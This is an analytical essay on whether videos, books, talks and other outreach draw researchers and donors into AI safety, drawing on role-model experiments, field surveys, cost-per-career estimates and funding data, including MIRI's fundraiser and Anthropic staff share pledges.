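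A visit raised the share of girls in the final year of the science track who went on to selective STEM programmes by 3.1 percentage points, from 11%. Their enrolment in male-dominated subjects such as physics and computer science rose by 3.4 points, from about 17%. The share entering any STEM degree rose by two points, which could have been chance. This rise was smaller because some of the girls were switching from biology and earth science. Pupils two years younger, who were about to choose a school track, made the same choices with or without a visit.

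*Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, by Porter and Serra, describes an experiment at Southern Methodist University in Dallas that had a larger effect with even less time. Two women who had studied economics there each spoke for 15 minutes in four introductory classes, which the researchers had picked at random from ten. The talks raised the share of women majoring in economics by eight percentage points, from a base of 9%. This estimate compares the change from the previous year in the classes that had visitors with the change in those that did not.

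With only ten classes, random selection didn't produce similar groups. Women made up 38% of the students in the visited classes and 51% in the others, and the visited classes had more first-year students. Porter and Serra adjusted for these differences, but the result still depends on a small number of women. The visited classes had about 129 women, so an eight-point increase means about ten extra economics majors.

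Later trials suggest that this effect was unusually large. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, alumni gave similar 15-minute talks in 2018 and 2019. Patnaik, Pauley and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of same and opposite gender alumni speakers*, found that the talks raised the share of students taking intermediate economics by about two percentage points, compared with the 11 points Porter and Serra found among women for the equivalent course. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the Wisconsin one includes men and women who heard a speaker of the opposite sex. Female speakers increased women's take-up by 40%, according to the working paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Impacts of Same and Opposite Gender Alumni Speakers* (2023), whereas women's take-up in Dallas had roughly doubled.

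The Undergraduate Women in Economics Challenge, which funded Porter and Serra, also tried to attract women to economics at many other American colleges. *Seeking the Missing Women of Economics* (Avilova and Goldin, 2024) reports that the Challenge worked at liberal arts colleges but had no visible effect across large universities as a group. Some of the comparison universities may have made their own efforts, which would hide an effect. Universities that ran their own randomised trials had moderate success.

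The results can be converted into the number of people who had to be exposed for one more person to take the step.

| Exposure | Step taken | Increase in percentage points | People exposed per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short talks (Porter and Serra) | Women majoring in economics | 8 | 13 |
| Feature film (Riley) | University admission | 6 | 17 |
| One-hour visit (Breda and colleagues) | Final-year girls entering selective STEM programmes | 3.1 | 32 |
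| Alumni talk (Patnaik and colleagues) | Taking intermediate economics | 1.7 to 2.1 | 48 to 59 |

These rates are far higher than a YouTube channel could expect. The Siliconversations video produced an estimated one email sender per 213 views, even though sending the email took under a minute.

### Would a video watched at home do the same?

The successful experiments used a person the audience could relate to, reached people who were close to a decision, and took place where an obvious next step was available. They provide better evidence that some of these factors matter than others.

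There is good evidence that the choice of role model matters. Students in Wisconsin responded mainly to speakers of their own sex. In Dallas, two female economics students chose the speakers, partly for their charisma, after interviewing the seven who replied from a list of 18 graduates. Resemblance doesn't explain everything, though. Half of the French visitors were young researchers, who were closer to the pupils in age but had no detectable effect on girls' entry to selective programmes. Scientists employed by L'Oréal raised it by 5.4 points. They had permanent jobs and tended to be better paid than the researchers, and the girls they visited became more interested in scientific careers. In Uganda, younger pupils who, like the film's heroine, came from Kampala or were raised by their mothers alone benefited no more than others.

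This matters for AI safety, where a doctoral student might be the natural choice of speaker. The French researchers and employees weren't randomly assigned to schools, and the employees visited more private schools, so the comparison between them is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, it suggests that pupils want to see a job they would like to have as well as someone like themselves.

The evidence on timing is mixed. French pupils in their final year responded to role models' visits and those two years younger didn't, but the younger girls faced a different choice. The science track they were considering was already 47% female and kept nearly every option open, so there was less for a role model to change. Among final-year girls, visits in November and December seemed to do more than visits in January and February, when more of them had probably made up their minds, though the difference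 could be chance. Whether girls were qualified mattered more clearly than when the visit took place. Those in the top half of the national maths results became 6.5 percentage points more likely to enter a selective programme, while those in the bottom half hardly changed.

No experiment tested whether having a next step matters, because all the participants had one. The French pupils were about to apply through a national website, and the Dallas students could register for another economics course. The Law & Order figures suggest what may happen when places are limited. The number of people taking the entrance test rose more than the number of graduates, and law schools admitted a smaller share of applicants.

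A recording can influence people without a speaker in the room. The film in Riley's Uganda study did, and Breda and colleagues describe an experiment by Del Carpio and Guadalupe in which a virtual role model increased women's applications to a coding course. Riley also cites a trial in Ethiopia where short films about people who had escaped poverty still affected viewers' aspirations six months later. But the researchers in Uganda and Ethiopia invited people to a screening rather than relying on them to click on a video.

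A YouTube video reaches schoolchildren and retired people, and most viewers aren't applying for anything that month. They can also stop watching after a minute. Even people near a career decision may not respond, since the advertisements that 80,000 Hours aimed largely at students and graduates had disappointing results. A creator could get closer to the experimental conditions by releasing a video shortly before a course deadline and showing someone who had recently taken the course.

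Even a tiny effect could be worthwhile with a large enough audience. If a video had a thousandth of the effect of the French visits, a million viewers would yield about 31 additional people, which would matter in a field as small as AI safety. But no measurement supports the figure of a thousandth, and the true effect could be zero.

Another difference is that many AI risk videos describe a danger, whereas the speakers and films in the experiments showed someone succeeding. Breda and colleagues found that the most effective visitors made scientific careers attractive without dwelling on the shortage of women. The visits also increased, from 7% to about 12%, the share of final-year girls who agreed that women don't really like science, perhaps because hearing about the shortage made them look for a reason. A video that is mostly about how badly AI could go might likewise persuade some viewers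 that they can do nothing useful, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments tested a warning.

Some evidence suggests that explaining a field's work can lead people to choose it. Fricke, Grogger and Steinmayr, in *Exposure to Academic Fields and College Major Choice*, studied first-year university students who had to write a research paper in business, economics or law. Too many wanted business, so the university's allocation of subjects was close to random. Writing in economics made students 2.7 percentage points more likely to major in it. The effect came from topics that people don't usually associate with economics, which suggests that students learned the field was broader than they had thought. Robert Miles's videos about AI safety research could have a similar effect, but even writing a paper, which takes much longer than watching a video, changed the choice of fewer than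 three students in a hundred.

### From interest to a lasting career

Interest can be a poor guide to enrolment. The French visits changed which degrees girls chose without changing how much pupils said they enjoyed science. The visits did improve pupils' view of scientific jobs, including whether these were solitary or compatible with family life. Asking pupils only whether they liked science more would have missed the effect. Relying on reported interest can also overestimate the effect on enrolment. Half of the women who knew Scully said she had increased their interest in STEM, but most of them could have said so without ever taking a science course.

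People who enrolled because of the experiments seem to have coped well. Women from the visited classes in Dallas did as well as other women in the standard exam for intermediate economics. The Ugandan pupils who stayed in school did no worse in their final exams than those who would have stayed anyway. But Breda and colleagues followed pupils only into their first year of higher education, Riley as far as university admission, and Porter and Serra until students had declared a major, so their studies don't show whether anyone became a scientist or an economist.

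Choi and colleagues did look at later careers, with discouraging results. In a survey of graduates with an average age of 44, they compared people who had chosen their degrees when a few companies in a related industry were doing spectacularly well with people who had chosen at other times. For each standard deviation in how far those companies stood out, graduates earned about 0.9% less and were 4% more likely than usual to have left industries related to their degree. New lawyers' pay also fell by 2.6% after years when Law & Order had a larger audience.

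These figures cover everyone who graduated in a given year, so they can't show that the people attracted by famous companies were the ones who left. The likely cause is competition, since the number of graduates rose while the number of jobs stayed about the same. AI safety could have the same problem if outreach attracts applicants faster than organisations create posts. An extra applicant would then help only if they were better than the person who would otherwise have got the job, or if they raised money for work that nobody had planned to fund.

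## How did people now working on AI safety get there?

Most evidence on how people came to work on AI safety comes from funders and recruiters asking those already in the field. The experiments with films and visiting speakers instead started with an audience and followed it over time. The AI safety field is small enough for a survey to reach a good part of it. The number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than 1,000 in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*.

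### What people in the field credit

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran two detailed surveys of this kind, in 2020 and 2023. It wanted to know what had brought promising people into the field, partly to judge its own grants.

The 2020 survey went by invitation to people whom the funder or its advisers expected to do especially valuable work and, in most cases, already knew. Most were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to protect humanity's long-term future and includes AI safety. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the answers of up to 217 people to questions about 34 organisations, groups and pieces of content. Organisations got 60–70% of the credit, content such as books and blog posts got 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms got 10–20%. When another question also let people credit conversations with particular individuals, content got about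 15% and individuals got 30%. People who read a book often discuss it with a friend, so the book's share of the credit depends partly on whether they can credit the friend too.

The credit was spread too evenly for a few efforts to be more than 100 times as influential as the rest, as Rose had thought they might be. Still, the written work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer ranked with the most influential organisations.

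In 2023, 329 people named the four influences that had mattered most to their careers, this time without a list to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives the most common answers, some of which are shown below.

| Influence | People who listed it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
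| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Cold Takes (a blog) | 5 | 2% |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Before 2023 it was a much more common route into AI safety than it is now, which helps explain why its conferences and authors rank so high. MacAskill and Singer are best known for writing about charity and ethics, so their readers may have joined the movement first and heard about AI there.

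Respondents mentioned the writers in the table 106 times in total, more than they mentioned the university groups. Some probably named two or three writers, so fewer than 106 people account for that total, but writing for a general audience clearly contributed to many of these careers.

No YouTube channel appears in Bergal's list. The lowest count is five, so the list may omit a channel that three or four people named. AI in Context couldn't have appeared because it didn't exist yet. Robert Miles had been making videos for years by then, and Bergal elsewhere includes him among creators whose work has affected careers. His absence suggests that few of these 329 people would have put him in their top four.

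This finding is weaker evidence against video than it seems, because Bergal's team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that recruit and train people for the field. A programmer who discovered AI safety on YouTube, read papers alone and got a job without joining a group or attending a conference was unlikely to receive the survey. Sixty per cent of respondents listed a programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded, but the same team was asking the questions, which may have brought its grantees to mind. Most of the influences also dated from 2020 to 2022, whereas Rose thinks those in the earlier survey dated mainly from 2015 to 2018.

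Both surveys also recorded mostly successes, and left out people who read the same books and went into banking.

The effective altruism movement's 2024 survey covered a wider group, most of whom don't work on AI. Respondents were asked where they had first heard of the movement, which was a better way to find early influences that they might have left out of a top four. About 18% had heard of it from someone they knew, 16% from 80,000 Hours and 13% from a book, article or blog post. Only 2% of men and 0.4% of women named a video other than a TED talk. Podcasts brought in more people. Of the 136 who came through one, half had been listening to *Making Sense*, the philosopher Sam Harris's show, which has a large general audience. Popular media can therefore bring people into a movement like this, though video had brought in very few by 2024.

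### Harry Potter, *Superintelligence* and Robert Miles

Individual histories show how a book or video can influence someone in ways that a top-four list leaves out. Bergal collected nine histories from people who had started working on AI safety fairly recently, and acknowledges cherry-picking them.

Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction by Yudkowsky, when he was 14. It led him to effective altruism and to LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. He then went to a summer programme, joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge and had a careers call with 80,000 Hours. He still expected to go into finance, and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. He decided to try a year of AI safety internships instead, and afterwards took a job at Anthropic.

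Without the novel, Nanda might never have come across the forum or the movement. But the novel alone was not enough, since he considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague" until the call put him in touch with people who worked on it for a living.

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, read the same novel at school but didn't expect advanced AI soon until he encountered the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020. He ranks his university group first among his influences, Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* second, and the novel fourth. *The Precipice* is about threats to humanity's survival, and it convinced him that AI was the most urgent of them.

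Marius Hobbhahn's career is the hardest case in which to assign credit. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI that outperforms humans. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. But when Bergal asked what had mattered most, he talked about people he looked up to, grants that made the change affordable, and MATS, and didn't mention the book. If he had answered the 2023 survey the same way, the results would have shown no influence from Bostrom, even though the book may have started his career.

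None of the nine people credits a video with bringing them into AI safety. One of them, Aric Floyd, presents AI in Context and says he came to the field through invitations from people already in it and a 2022 workshop on AI risk.

A book takes hours to read, while the average view of the AI 2027 video lasted about ten minutes. People who get a free book often read it. *The Precipice* was one of three books that 80,000 Hours offered to new newsletter subscribers. When 80,000 Hours surveyed people who had received a book, 89% said they had read some of it and 38% all of it. These figures are probably too high, since people who ignored the book were less likely to answer.

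The best evidence for a video creator's influence concerns Miles. Three people credited him when they spoke to Abramovitch, and a survey provides further evidence. In early 2021, AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in joining the field, spreading the questionnaire as widely as it could. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, one of the survey's organisers later estimated from the timing of the responses that half had come from Miles's audience. The analysis covers 89 people in industry and 31 in academia who answered a question about what would help them. If the estimate holds for them, about 60 of Miles's viewers cared enough to fill in a questionnaire about careers in AI safety.

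Miles may account for half the respondents in one survey, yet he doesn't appear in the published results of another. Much of the difference probably comes from whom the organisers asked. AI Safety Support heard from people outside the field who were interested in it, while Coefficient Giving mostly heard from people who were already in the field or seemed likely to enter it. Miles could have attracted a large share of the first group without many of them reaching the second.

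The organiser also estimated, very roughly and from memory, that 20% to 70% of respondents had asked for help that already existed but that they hadn't heard of. If even the low end is right, many interested viewers were held up by not knowing where to go next, which a creator could have told them at the end of a video.

### How many viewers become researchers?

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, and a survey finds that half of them have watched a certain video. If 5 million people have watched it in total, only 500 of those viewers, or one in 10,000, work on AI safety. Many researchers can therefore have seen a video even though very few of its viewers become researchers.

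Even one in 10,000 would overstate the video's effect. People who work on AI safety tend to watch videos about it, so some of the 500 would have seen it after they got their jobs. Others would have joined the field without seeing it.

A small university group can look unimportant in a survey of the field because it reaches few people. If five of its 200 members became researchers, they would make up 0.5% of a field of 1,000, even though one in 40 members had entered the field. To estimate what another $100,000 would achieve, a funder needs to know what share of the people a program reaches change careers because of it, and how much it costs to reach them.

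Nobody has measured what share of viewers change careers because of a popular video about AI risk, so the best available substitute is to assume a rate. The AI 2027 video had 8.9 million views in December 2025 and cost about $160,000. If one career change resulted from every 100,000 views, the video would have produced 89, at about $1,800 each. At one per million views, it would have produced about nine, at about $18,000 each. The table adds a lower rate and the channel's second video, which cost slightly more and had fewer views.

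| Career changes per view | AI 2027 video | Cost of each | MechaHitler video | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 89 | $1,800 | 27 | $6,400 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9 | $18,000 | 3 | $64,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.9 | $180,000 | 0.3 | $640,000 |

Eighty-nine extra people would have enlarged the 2025 field by almost 9%, and nine by less than 1%. Even with nine, the cost of $18,000 each would be low for people who may do decades of useful work. At one in 10 million, the video would probably have produced one researcher or none, and its makers would need another justification for it.

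The channel's subscriber growth gives a rough check on which rate is realistic, and it doesn't clearly rule out either the highest or the middle rate. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that the AI 2027 video brought in about 197,000 new subscribers. If every career change came from among them, the highest rate would require one in 2,200 to join the field, and the middle rate one in 22,000.

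The other comparison is with Miles, whose own channel and appearances on Computerphile have had an estimated 143 million viewer minutes, or about 14 million views at ten minutes each. At the highest rate, one career per 100,000 views, he would be responsible for about 140 careers. That is more than a tenth of the field in 2025, which seems like too many for someone who doesn't appear in the 2023 results. The middle rate, one per million, gives 14, which may be too low, since Abramovitch's informal inquiries alone turned up three such cases. Miles's true rate could lie between the two. However, his audience is unusually technical, and AI in Context was made for a much broader one, so one in a million is a safer guess for the AI 2027 video than one in 100,000.

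The table also attributes each career change entirely to the video. 80,000 Hours gives only part of the credit to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of those workers about 10% more likely to join, which is equivalent to nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an illustration that nobody has measured. If 89 viewers of the AI 2027 video changed careers and a tenth of each change is attributed to the video, the cost per career rises from $1,800 to $18,000.

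BlueDot's numbers are also a reason to be cautious about how much credit its courses get. If nearly 1,000 people in a field of just over 1,000 came from those courses, almost everyone in the field must have taken one. More likely, the two counts use different definitions or dates, or the field has grown a lot since 2025. Many students may also have already been planning to work in AI safety when they signed up.

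Finally, the $160,000 covers only the video. Somebody else pays for the courses, grants and supervision that turn an interested viewer into a researcher. Hobbhahn, for example, needed a grant and a place at MATS as well as Bostrom's book.

### Years between watching and working

80,000 Hours reports an average of two years between first contact and a change of career plans. The AI 2027 video came out in July 2025, which suggests that half or more of the career changes it causes may not have happened by the end of 2026 and would be missed by a count made now.

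The two-year average covers very different cases. Hobbhahn was given *Superintelligence* in 2015 and began part-time safety research in 2022, while a commenter on Bergal's post reports often seeing people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. The starting points also differ, since someone who joins a course has already decided to take the subject seriously and a viewer of one video is still wondering whether to.

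Some influences only speed up a decision. Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, thinks friends at Oxford who already cared about AI safety may have brought forward her interest by about six months. That interest then led to a summer fellowship. Her colleague Julian Hazell says a grant and a fellowship were very important to his career, but that he would probably have entered the field anyway. If a video has the same effect on someone, it adds months of work rather than a whole career. Those months would matter more if dangerous AI is coming soon.

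Interest in AI safety training has grown quickly. BlueDot Impact had 400 participants in 2022, and trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. More than 10,000 people have now taken its courses. Applications to MATS have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. BlueDot's fastest growth on record, in 2024, came before the video channel AI in Context existed. Over the same years, chatbots made AI a subject of everyday conversation, and BlueDot raised money and offered more courses. The totals for BlueDot and MATS don't show how many people came because of a video and how many came because they had used ChatGPT or had a friend on the course.

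### Can the field take more people?

About 2,200 people entered the selection process for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, which places around 120 fellows with about 100 mentors (MATS, 2026). That is roughly 18 people per place. SPAR, a part-time online programme, is easier to get into. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* puts the chance of acceptance in autumn 2025 at about 20% for people who applied to several projects.

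Applicants like these need someone to supervise them. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers was holding back technical AI safety. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can work independently from the start. They rely heavily on having worked with a candidate before, or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. Someone who has learned about AI safety mainly from YouTube has no such connections, and will usually need a fellowship to make them.

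If the AI 2027 video inspired 89 people to win research fellowships and the number of fellowships stayed the same, they would displace 89 other applicants. The gain would be the difference in ability between the new fellows and the applicants they displaced, which could be large for a few exceptional people but is likely to be small for a typical extra applicant. 80,000 Hours thinks that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the second best, and that organisations sometimes leave a position unfilled because no applicant is good enough.

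The 80,000 Hours job board offers some evidence of what happens when more people apply. For its *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 new placements through the board. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, people from the board made up about 21% of the top candidates. Employers also got more weak applications from the board than in 2024, but their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10, so the extra applications seem to have been only a minor problem. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many of the weaker candidates came through its advertisements or videos.

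AI may make it harder for beginners to get into AI safety. Managers told MATS Research that experienced engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, who often accept bad code without noticing. Organisations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors for technical work and will put more value on judgment about which research is worth doing. A student who sees a video today and takes two years to change plans could arrive as the entry-level jobs are disappearing. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, but accepted that this applies much less to policy and communication. Another replied that even in research, newcomers can use AI systems to make up for their lack of experience.

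The shortage of places is worst for would-be researchers. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will complete programmes in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows in all other kinds of work. Meanwhile, employers struggle to find people to run programmes and manage operations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job it advertised at the same time to help run the fellowship.

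Employers don't always want experienced specialists, either. In *Survey results*, Barnes (2025) writes that newcomers can contribute without ten years' experience or a rare skill if they take initiative and are willing to learn. This conclusion comes from a survey by Barnes and a colleague of 38 people running organisations in the field. It is somewhat at odds with the MATS Research interviews, perhaps because Barnes was writing to encourage job hunters, or because a bright generalist with some knowledge of AI safety is easier to employ than a junior researcher who needs a mentor.

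If so, popular videos could be more useful for recruiting people other than young researchers. Respondents to the 2020 survey first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20 on average, and the groups that influenced them most were at universities such as Oxford and Stanford. Recruiters already know how to reach those students in person. A mass audience also includes experienced managers, engineers and civil servants outside student groups. MATS Research found that organisations working on policy particularly want people who have worked in government and understand how it makes decisions, which is hard to learn from a course. One such viewer might help the field more than several more applicants for the same fellowship, but only if the video makes clear that the field needs people like them.

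## Does outreach bring in donors?

Grants pay for most of the fellowships and salaries in AI safety, so a viewer who gives money can help without working in the field. How much they help depends heavily on how rich they are.

### Who pays for AI safety

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders, with amounts in millions of dollars.

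| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
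| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Many of these figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks. Even so, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and expects to supply a little over half in 2026. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is providing the other $34 million.

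In a field like this, one large donor can easily give more than all the small ones combined. For example, the *Support us* page of Epoch AI, a research group, lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026.

If a video reaches 10 million people and one in 10,000 gives $100, it raises $100,000. A 1% chance that one viewer gives $10 million is worth the same on average. But 99 out of 100 videos with that chance would attract no large donor, so a creator who judged each video by the money it raised would learn almost nothing about its chance of attracting one.

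Several funders are looking for large gifts. Coefficient seeks partners who will give more than $250,000 a year, Longview's private funds start at $100,000, and Lightcone Commons asks donors to consider giving at least $50,000. Someone with $100 can still give through Manifund or directly to an organisation.

More money doesn't always mean more work gets done. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably distribute more than $30 million in their first year. He said that without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which was encouraging readers to become grantmakers, but other large funders told 80,000 Hours the same thing. If they are right, a viewer who becomes a good grantmaker could help the field more than one who gives a few thousand dollars.

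Small donors can still matter to groups that large funders avoid. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to pause AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient has acknowledged that funding is too concentrated, and in 2025 it urged other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

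### The money expected from Anthropic

The next large group of donors already works in AI. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026. About half of its 5,300 employees take part in a programme for pledging shares to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each one pledged by newer employees. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with another $53 billion.

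If 1% of that $76 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $760 million, more than all the funders in Manifund's table combined gave in 2025. But nobody knows what share AI safety will get, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are also preparing for the money (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will use donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity and have no deadline for paying it out.

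Anthropic's seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their own shares, worth about $112 billion at the initial price. The company's filing describes the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. TNW reported that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that a year would provide $37 billion for all causes. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* calls that rate reasonable but warns that the total depends on the value of two volatile companies.

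Popular videos probably had little to do with making Anthropic's founders and staff donors. Two of the founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, were already discussing which charities did the most good when they shared a car as doctoral students. Another, Ben Mann, published an essay in 2019 on why he considered himself an effective altruist. Outreach might still affect which causes the staff choose. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that they will favour groups that test AI systems or do alignment research, and that PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive much. MIRI's book argues that companies like Anthropic must stop what they are doing, which is hard to ask of staff whose fortunes depend on it.

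### How some large donors came to the cause

Tallinn is the clearest case of public writing reaching a major donor. By his own account, he came across Yudkowsky's essays online in the late 2000s, after eBay had bought Skype, and arranged to meet him. He later gave money to MIRI and helped found the Future of Life Institute and a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge. The essays led to the first meeting, but years of conversation with researchers followed, and nobody can say how much he would have given if he had only read the essays. They were also long, demanding and written for a small readership, so they are weak evidence that short videos for a general audience would bring in donors. In 2025, about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

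Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in January 2015, five months after he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The book may have strengthened his concern, but he was worried before it came out. In June 2014 he told the television channel CNBC that he had invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on a dangerous technology. His contact with the institute better explains why the money went there and why it came then. He sat on its advisory board and attended its conference in Puerto Rico less than two weeks before it announced the gift.

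Later in 2015, Musk helped found OpenAI, which became one of the companies that AI safety campaigners most want to restrain. A rich person who accepts the warnings about AI may decide that the best response is to build it first.

Tuna and Moskovitz took a less direct route to funding AI safety. Tuna has credited Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* with shaping her approach to giving. She and Moskovitz then worked with GiveWell, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI in 2012. By 2016, Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and the couple's grantmaking followed. A popular book therefore contributed to the largest source of money in AI safety, but it was about global poverty, and professional advisers made the connection to AI.

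These histories have the same weakness as researchers' career stories, because people trace the influences on donors but rarely on those who didn't give. Bill Gates, for example, also recommended *Superintelligence* in 2015, but his foundation continued to concentrate on health, poverty and education.

### What MIRI raised after its book

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser is the best available evidence on smaller donors. It began about ten weeks after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, when interviews with its authors had received millions of views. MIRI hoped to raise $4.4 million from donors. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

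Of these, 195 were new donors, who gave 38% of the money, or about $685,000. They gave an average of $3,500 each, so most were not podcast viewers making small donations. The book may have brought in many of them, but some could have followed MIRI for years. MIRI hadn't run a fundraiser since 2019, so anyone who became interested after that hadn't seen one. The book could also have led some of the 155 returning donors to give more.

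The new donors also helped MIRI get more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations. Without them, MIRI would have received only about $1.1 million in matching funds, nearly $500,000 less. However, the fund could have given that $500,000 to another AI safety group, so the larger match may not have increased total funding for the field.

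About 71% of the donations arrived on or after December 25, and almost a third on December 31, when both the matching offer and the American tax year ended. Many willing donors seem to have needed a deadline. A book or video that convinces people of AI risk may raise little money until someone asks them to donate.

MIRI's donor base seems to have grown more slowly than its audience. In summer 2015, it raised $631,957 from 263 donors. Ten years later, after a bestseller and far more publicity, it had about a third more donors, who gave nearly three times as much before adjusting for inflation. MIRI had largely moved from funding technical research to warning the public by 2025, which may have put off some earlier supporters. A fall in cryptocurrency prices late that year may also have reduced giving, since MIRI has often relied on donors who hold cryptocurrency.

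In January 2026, an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Moskovitz's gift was more than five times what the 350 people had given together. The book may have helped persuade him, but MIRI doesn't give his reasons, and the grantmaker he funds had supported MIRI years before.

### Giving after September 2026

On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million to AI safety on September 14, and the company Mercor announced a $5 million research fund the next day.

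The publicity probably didn't prompt Beckers to create the fund. He had co-founded his foundation in 2023, it had been making grants since then, and people rarely plan a €50 million fund in five days. The effect on Lightcone Commons, which pools money from several donors, is less clear. The amount it expected to distribute in its first round rose from $15–25 million in July to about $45 million by November. Some donors may have added money because of what they read in September. The site no longer lists how much each of its largest donors gave, so the increase could also have come from Tallinn and Moskovitz, who had both offered millions in July.

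More money also went into politics, as *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in mid-October. Two days later, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described political committees that favour AI safety as major funders. Their main opponent, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from technology investors but reported no new donations in the third quarter.

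At least some of the safety side's money came from an AI company before Coxon resigned. Anthropic had given $20 million to one such group, Public First Action, by March 2026, and its total for the year reached $40 million by November. To see whether the publicity led ordinary people to donate, an organisation would need to compare its weekly number of first-time donors before and after September 9. Totals that combine companies, billionaires and small donors can't show this.

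### What news coverage does for other causes

Research on natural disasters gives stronger evidence that publicity can bring in money. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, a 2007 study by Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, examined about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002. Badly hit countries attract both more coverage and more aid, so a simple comparison would be weak evidence that coverage increases aid. The economists therefore looked at disasters that coincided with the Olympic Games or other big stories, which push disasters off television news without changing how much help the victims need. A disaster during the Olympics had to cause about three times as many deaths as one at another time to have the same chance of receiving American relief.

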